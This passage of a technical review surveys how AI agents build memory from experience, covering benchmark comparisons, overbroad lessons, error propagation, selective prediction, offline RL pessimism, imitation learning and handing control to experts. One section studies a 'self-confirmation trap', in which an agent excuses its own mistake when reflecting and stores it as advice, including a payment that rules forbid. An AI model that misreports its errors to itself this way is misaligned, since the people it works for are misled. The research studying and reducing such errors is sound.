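Li and colleagues report that with Kimi K3, full transcripts did best on all four of their measures, including the slope of a line fitted to the scores, although their average score and EvoTest's round to the same figure. With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest and Reflexion both had higher best and average scores than full transcripts. With GPT-5 Mini, a weaker model, full transcripts had the highest average score, Reflexion had the highest best score, and EvoTest had the largest gain.

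Three trials per game are too few to settle most of these comparisons. With Kimi K3, transcripts beat EvoTest's best score by 0.9 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. EvoTest's 5.2-point lead with Opus 5 is a little under two standard errors. The difference in gain between transcripts and EvoTest with Kimi K3 is much clearer, at more than four standard errors. The methods also differ in several ways at once, so even a clear difference would not show that summarising was responsible.

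Summaries may be more useful when the details of a task keep changing. In the games that changed between episodes, Opus 5 had a best score of 75.5 with Reflexion and 65.5 with transcripts. In the games that stayed the same, it scored slightly higher with transcripts. Kimi K3 did not show this pattern, so it may be specific to Opus 5 or due to chance. Summaries can also be cheaper. An Opus 5 episode cost about $3.09 with full transcripts and $0.79 with Reflexion.

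Agent Workflow Memory gained little with either model, and with GPT-5 Mini its scores fell by 2.9 points over the episodes. The method discards failures, which show which ideas are wrong in a game with hidden rules. *CoEx* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) adds that examples of past success encourage agents to repeat known actions instead of exploring. But Agent Workflow Memory also stores workflows instead of lessons or transcripts, so the missing failures may not be the only reason for its poor results.

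### How one failure became a rule

In GemForge, one of the 20 games, players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. In one trial, Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest fused jade with opal and got slag. Its instructions at first accurately recorded this as the only fusion it had tried. By the fifth episode, they included a rule never to fuse any gems from the second or third tier. This ruled out many combinations it had not tested, including one that works.

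One failure is weak evidence for such a broad rule. A reasoner who started by treating every success rate as equally likely should still give the next combination a 1/3 chance of working. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 in its five episodes, in a game with a maximum score of 791. The ban made it harder for the agent to improve, but it did not cause the plateau, because the score had stopped rising before the ban appeared.

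An agent can make the same mistake even when it still has the original evidence. In another trial, Opus 5 used OpenCode, which kept earlier episodes in the same session. After a fusion failed, Opus 5 concluded "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan that scored 426. Li and colleagues argue that full transcripts at least let an agent go back and revise such a conclusion. They also say the EvoTest case does not show that summarising caused the overall differences between methods.

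### Comparison with people

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The best scores of the top player in each game averaged 84.3, compared with 81.8 for the best agent, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. This comparison favours people because it uses only the luckiest and most skilled of more than 20 players but averages each agent's three trials. The average student's best score was 43.6, and only one of the 31 agent set-ups scored lower.

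In the games that stayed the same, Li and colleagues measured how similar each episode's actions were to those of the episode before, on a scale from 0 to 1. The top three human players in each game averaged 0.54, while Opus 5 averaged 0.66 across the six methods. After a drop in score, these players beat their own record in the next episode 33% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 5. The players' 33% comes from only 39 drops, and top players are not typical, but the results fit the idea that agents stay too long with a strategy that partly works.

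### Errors that spread through memory

Keeping everything has its own risks, because agents tend to copy what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too. If that output was wrong, the agent could repeat the error, store the result and copy it again later. They tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, that started with a small set of examples and could add their own work:

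| What the agent added | Questions about health records | Planning a car's path | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the known answers | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. Strict selection did best, but it used correct answers that an agent would not normally have. Discarding failures helped here but not in Learn2Play Bench because these agents imitated stored cases, so a wrong one did direct harm. A player looking for a hidden rule needs to know what has failed.

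Deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects. Suppose the delivery agent stores the rule "avoid the ring road" after one traffic jam and follows it for a month. None of that month's trips use the ring road, so if the agent then deletes the rule and writes new advice from the successful trips, the new advice will probably avoid the ring road too. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction".

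The paper's evidence that harmful advice leads to more harmful advice is only suggestive. Advice was flagged as harmful if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings, new advice was more likely to be flagged if it came from transcripts influenced by flagged advice. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But some advice may have come up mainly in hard tasks, so it could have been flagged without being harmful, and the paper does not give the group sizes.

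Wang and colleagues have better evidence that storing advice can be worse than writing it afresh. Their method keeps transcripts, writes advice for the current task when this seems useful, and then discards the advice. Across three open models and three kinds of task, agents using it succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for agents that kept only transcripts, 49.0% for those that kept only advice and 49.3% for those that kept both. In a closer comparison, agents wrote advice in the same way but either discarded or stored it. Discarding was better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 points.

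### Advice that agents ignore

A false lesson does harm only if the agent acts on it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' stored experience to see whether their performance changed. Emptying the transcripts or replacing them with unrelated ones usually made performance much worse, but replacing written lessons with irrelevant text, or even with strings of symbols, often made almost no difference.

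The same was true of agents that had only lessons. Removing the lessons made these agents less successful, but scrambling the content mostly did not. Zhao and colleagues think this is partly because many lessons are too vague to guide a decision. A rise in scores after an agent starts keeping lessons is therefore not good evidence that the lessons are true, or even that the agent is using their content.

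More specific advice can affect how well an agent performs. Wang and colleagues gave an agent ready-made instructions for 30 tasks that involved operating apps. Its success rate was 23% without instructions, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong instructions did little harm on average, perhaps because the agent was already failing most of the tasks.

### The self-confirmation trap

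The same model often acts, judges its own work and writes the lesson. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent makes a mistake, endorses or excuses it when reflecting, and stores it as advice. Suppose an agent tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the airline's rules forbid, and the system rejects the payment. If the agent blames the order of its steps, it may store advice to reorder them and try again, which still recommends the forbidden payment. An accurate note that the payment failed would not count as a trap.

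To reduce such errors, Zhu and colleagues had two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compared the four attempts and proposed lessons. The first two models then reviewed each lesson separately, and the agent stored it only if both approved.

They compared this with three other methods on customer-service tasks for a shop. Three people judged whether each lesson was a trap, without knowing which method had produced it. The lessons came from tasks with at least one failed attempt, so the rates do not apply to stored lessons in general.

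| How the agent built its memory | Lessons that were traps | Success on tasks seen before | Success on new tasks | Tokens used to build memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0 |
| One attempt, own reflection | 22% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 1.00 |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% | 83.3% | 82.9% | 1.10 |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts compared | 11% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 1.63 |
| Separate roles | 5% | 88.6% | 87.0% | 1.85 |

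The last column is relative to simple reflection, which barely helped on new tasks. Building the memory with separate roles took 85% more tokens than simple reflection, and about 13% more than comparing four attempts by one model. Agents using the separate-roles memory then needed about 11% fewer tokens per task than those using the four-attempt version.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons each method produced, so a method with a low trap rate may not have produced fewer traps. They tested directly whether traps cause harm, using new tasks for which the agent would normally retrieve one. In 60 runs with the bad lesson, the agent repeated the mistake 50% of the time and completed 40% of the tasks. With the lesson removed, it repeated the mistake 30% of the time and completed 55% of the tasks. With the lesson corrected, the rates were 20% and 65%. Because they chose cases in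 which a trap was likely to matter, the average effect across all tasks is probably smaller.

### What the reviewers caught

Before review, 80% of the proposed lessons were correct. Out of every 100 proposed lessons, the two reviewers together kept about 66 correct ones and 2 wrong ones. They rejected about 18 wrong lessons and 14 correct ones.

A second reviewer is useful only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. One reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other approved 32%. Both approved the same wrong lesson in 12% of cases, close to the 12.8% (0.40 × 0.32) expected if their mistakes were unrelated. This is encouraging because both reviewers had attempted the tasks themselves and could have shared misunderstandings.

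Each part's contribution to the method's results is less clear. Review raised success on familiar tasks from 87.1% to 88.6% when a separate model had written the lessons. Adding a similar double review to the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank raised success only from 86.0% to 86.4%. When one model filled every role, success was between 86.6% and 87.1%, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much these results varied between runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

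Reviewers can reject the GemForge ban as too broad, but they only read existing transcripts, so they cannot find out which untested combinations work. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test each lesson before storing it. In a preliminary study, they found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones on tasks that only looked similar to the original. Some of these lessons were useful once the researchers narrowed the conditions for applying them.

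One method compares the agent's performance with and without a lesson on three sets of tasks: tasks where the lesson should help, similar-looking tasks where it might not apply, and tasks the agent could already do. The agent stores the lesson if it helps enough on the first set and does little harm on the others. If a lesson fails and its failures are concentrated in one kind of case, the method narrows the conditions for using it and tests it once more. With this method, 3.6% of the lessons agents stored were harmful.

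The method needs tasks whose results a program can check. It could also miss a ban like the one in GemForge, because an agent that would not have tried the working combination without the ban would score the same either way.

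## How can an agent find and handle the gaps in its experience?

An agent can't learn from old transcripts what an untried combination would do, but it can often tell that a new case lies outside its experience, because that requires only a description of the case, not its outcome.

### Certifying accuracy or declining

Suppose the delivery agent assumes that jobs are on time up to some distance from the depot and late beyond it. In its records, every job up to 20 km was on time and every job from 21 km was late. Any cut-off between 20 and 21 km fits these records, and these cut-offs give different predictions only for addresses in that gap. If 1% of the addresses on a new list lie in the gap, the agent will be wrong about at most 1% of the list, whichever of these cut-offs it picks. If 30% lie there, it could be wrong about up to 30%.

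Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, develop this kind of check into a general model. The learner has training cases with outcomes and new cases without them. It must either decline or certify a rule, and it must meet two conditions with high probability:

- If it certifies a rule, the rule's error rate on the new cases is below a chosen limit.
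- If the new cases come from the same population as the training cases, it certifies a rule. Otherwise a learner could meet the first condition by always declining.

When cases have many features, the gap can be hard to map. Another method compares the averages of features, and of products of features such as distance × parcel weight, between the training cases and the new ones. If any average differs noticeably, the learner declines to predict. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and predicts "on time" where the polynomial is positive. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training cases must also nearly agree on the new ones.

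These checks are fast only for certain sets of rules, such as small decision trees, and certain training populations, such as those with normally distributed features. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for some other sets of rules, certifying takes far longer than ordinary learning. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks.

### Answering only some cases

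In selective prediction, an agent answers some cases and declines others. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used labelled pictures to work out how confident a trained network had to be for its error rate to stay below a target. When their network had to classify every picture in a test on small photographs in ten categories, it got about 93.5% of them right. When it answered only the 79% it was most confident about, its error rate could be kept below 1%, with 99.9% statistical confidence. This guarantee depends on new pictures coming from the same source as the labelled ones.

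Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, do without that assumption. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a rule to the records.
2. Look for a rival rule that agrees with the first on the records but disagrees with it on many of the new cases.
3. Decline the cases on which the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat until no rival disagrees on more than a small share of the new cases.

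The true rule fits the records, so it is one of the possible rivals. When the search ends, the agent's rule can therefore be wrong about only a small share of the new cases. The agent will also rarely decline cases like those in its records, because every rival gave the same answers as its rule on the recorded cases.

The agent needs the list of new cases. Suppose jobs run late during an unknown rush hour, but every job in the records was on time. The rush hour could fall in any gap between the recorded delivery times, and an agent that declined to predict in every gap would decline almost every job. With the list, it can decline only in the gaps that contain many new jobs and predict "on time" elsewhere. If the rush hour falls in one of the other gaps, it will affect few of the new jobs.

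However, the guarantee does not limit how many new cases the agent declines. An agent with only city records might decline every rural job. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such uneven refusals can be harmful, and say it is then better to collect more varied training data, even if that is more expensive.

Neither certification nor selective prediction can detect a change in how familiar cases turn out. If a bridge closes and more rural jobs run late, the list of addresses looks the same, so the agent will trust its old rule. Klivans and colleagues prove that no certificate can guarantee an error rate below a fixed fraction of λ, the lowest total error that any single rule can have on the two populations. The agent needs new outcomes to notice the change. If the rural on-time rate fell from 50% to 30%, 100 rural jobs would usually be enough to show it.

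### Pessimism about little-tried actions

An agent can't always decline, because it may have to choose some action. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn a policy from a fixed set of records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives medical treatment and online education as examples, because an agent that experimented freely could harm patients or students.

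The optimiser's curse is more dangerous here, because the agent gets no later trips to correct an overestimate. Suppose the delivery agent has one well-known route that is on time 70% of the time, and 20 others with three recorded trips each. If each of the 20 is really on time 50% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one has a perfect record. An agent that picks the highest average will then choose a worse route than the well-known one.

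A pessimistic agent instead values each action by the low end of its plausible range. With Hoeffding's bound and 95% confidence, two of the routes compare like this:

| Route | Trips | On time | Average | Margin | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 630 | 70% | 4.5 points | 65.5% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 100% | 78.4 points | 21.6% |

The agent chooses A. If every action's true value lies within its margin, then:

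value of chosen action ≥ its low end ≥ low end of best action ≥ value of best action − 2 × margin of best action

The agent therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best action. If the best action makes up 1/C of N records, this maximum loss is proportional to √(C/N). *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee of this form. For C = 10 and N = 10,000, the agent loses at most 8.6 percentage points.

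The coverage condition requires the best action to appear often enough in the records. Bad actions can be rare or missing, because the agent will not choose them. Theorists call this condition "single-policy coverage". The stricter "all-policy coverage" requires good records for every policy the agent might consider. In tasks with several steps, the records must cover both the actions the best policy would take and the situations it would lead to.

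The drawback is that good actions with few or no records stay untried. If route B's true on-time rate is 90%, choosing A lowers the agent's chance of arriving on time by 20 percentage points. B would need about 31 recorded trips at that rate for the low end of its range to pass A's, but an agent that always takes A will never add them. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the agent need not believe anything false about B, since its range of 22% to 100% includes the true rate. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, for one class of problems, no other method could do much better with the same records.

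Pessimism is not always the best choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that choosing the most common action does better when the best action makes up more than half of the records, as it might if a skilled driver produced them. If the driver takes the best route 80% of the time, the chance that another route is the most common in 100 records is less than one in a billion. But the agent may not know how skilled the driver was.

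### Learning from a teacher

Copying is riskier in longer tasks because an imitator's actions affect which situations it meets next. Suppose the delivery agent learns to steer from a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. If a small error takes the agent close to the kerb, it has no example of how to get back, because the driver never went there.

Suppose the agent has a probability ε of going wrong at each step, and does everything wrong after its first mistake. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly:

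ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the total. If the agent could instead recover from each mistake at a cost of five steps, the total would be 5εT. For ε = 0.1%, the exact figures are:

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps without recovery | Wrong steps if each mistake costs five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 2.0 |

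Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the learner on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

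For plain imitation, the extra cost can be as high as T²ε. For DAgger, it is about uTε, where u is the most one mistake can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows roughly in proportion to T, but if a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and DAgger loses its advantage. In DAgger's bound, ε is the error rate on the situations the learners reached, which may be harder to learn than the teacher's own.

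In one test, a program learned from a person how to steer a kart round a floating track in a video game. Training on more laps of the person's driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In a version of Super Mario Bros., programs trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because their teacher always jumped well before reaching an obstacle and so never showed them how to get free.

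DAgger's main drawback is how much of the teacher's time it takes. The kart experiment ran for 20 rounds of about 1,000 images each, so the teacher had to give about 20,000 answers. The Mario experiment needed about 100,000, but its teacher was a planning program. The learner also has to make mistakes to learn from them, which is acceptable in a video game but not on an unsafe bridge.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the loss from plain imitation need not grow quadratically with T, the number of steps in the task. Its result for deterministic teachers assumes that the learner's set of candidate rules includes the teacher's, and that one rule applies at every step. With a suitable training objective, the chance that the learner departs from the teacher at least once during the task is then roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of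 demonstrations, however long the task is. A departure can spoil at most T steps, so the expected loss grows only in proportion to T, and asking the teacher during training brings no general improvement. The kart program probably did not meet the first assumption, because it calculated its steering as a simple weighted sum of pixel colours.

### Handing over control

The teacher's answers during training may not help if conditions change later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) therefore extends Rejectron to tasks with many steps. The agent has demonstrations from its training environment and recordings of the situations an expert met in the new environment, without the expert's actions. It trains several policies that fit the demonstrations and follows one of them. When the others disagree with that policy enough, the agent hands control to an expert for the rest of the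 task.

Goel and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, with changes such as a pendulum becoming 40% heavier. When the agent could hand over to the expert, the gap between its unaided score and the expert's shrank by between 51% (for a walking robot with weakened motors) and 99.8% (for the pendulum). In the training environments, where the agent didn't need help, it handed over in only 1.6% to 6.2% of attempts.

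Part of the improvement comes from the expert's own work after taking over. The method limits unnecessary requests for help in the training environment, but if the new environment is very different, the agent could hand over control nearly every time. The method also assumes an expert is always available at no cost.

The agent can also fail to notice that it needs help. When the researchers gave the walking robot a single shove at the start, handing over closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked familiar. In one version of the game Freeway, the expert had taken the same action in every training situation, so copies trained on those demonstrations never disagreed and the agent never handed over. Agreement among policies is weak evidence that the agent needs no help if they all learned from the same narrow examples.

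### Hedging after limited training

If nobody can help, the agent has to allow for its own uncertainty. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the enclosure windows, and looking works 95% of the time in any zoo. With enough training, the robot can read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo, it would do better to look through the windows unless it can read more than 95% of new maps correctly.

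Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training leaves an agent unsure which environment it is in, even when it can see everything around it. They model this as a game in which an environment is drawn at random from those that fit the agent's training experience, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The agent isn't told which was drawn. If the agent's prior is right, a policy's average score in this game equals its expected score in a new environment.

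The best policy in the game may not be the best one for any single environment. A robot that knew which zoo it was in would go straight to the otters, so looking through windows is never the best policy for a particular zoo. A robot that doesn't know which zoo it is in looks through windows to hedge between the possible zoos and to gather information.

A guessing task shows why information gathered along the way matters. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. Suppose it thinks the picture is 60% likely to show a shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a dress:

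| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | No limit |
| Guess at random with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% | 2.0 |
| Guess at random with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
| Start with "shirt" and rule out each wrong guess | 0.5 |

The best fixed probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the agent's beliefs, or about 47%, 33% and 19%. In an experiment with ten kinds of clothing, a standard reinforcement learning agent used the first strategy and repeated its wrong guesses. It had learned the right label for every training picture, so it had never needed a second guess.

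An agent should hedge more when it is less sure, so adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not solve the problem. Thompson sampling reflects the agent's uncertainty, but it explores to improve long-run learning, and an agent with a single attempt may not have time to benefit.

As a practical approximation, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping sets of game levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them to keep any action that one of them favoured. The combined policy did better than a standard method on new levels of three games and about as well on a fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, the standard method ended up worse than its untrained starting policy, but the combined policy did not.

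### Choosing the training experience

Developers can also fill gaps before deployment, for example with minimax-regret training, which looks for the levels where an agent does worst. The best training environment sometimes differs from the one where the agent will work. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports such cases and compares them to a tennis player who prepares for an outdoor match by practising indoors, away from the wind.

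They made 60 variations of the games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. In some, they added noise to the probabilities of what happens next, so that a move occasionally led to a position that the normal rules would not allow. In these noisy games, they compared agents trained in the same noisy game with agents trained in the version without noise. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and they averaged the results of 500 agents.

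In many of the games, the agents trained without noise did better. The effect also appeared when the game's characters changed. For example, PacMan agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

The advantage tended to appear when both kinds of agent had tried mostly the same actions in the same situations during training. When their exploration differed more, the agents trained in the noisy game usually did better. Bono and colleagues also report a correlation between exploration and performance, but its sign conflicts with their definitions, so the comparison between groups of games is clearer evidence. Noise may simply slow learning. If it doubles the standard deviation of an action's results, an agent needs four times as many trials to estimate the action's value equally well.

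This explanation would fit the condition about exploration, because training without noise can give clearer information about the situations an agent visits but none about those it never reaches. Developers can't easily use the condition to choose a training environment, because they would have to train both kinds of agent to check it. The main experiments used simple methods that keep a separate estimate for every action in every situation, so the result may not carry over to large neural networks.
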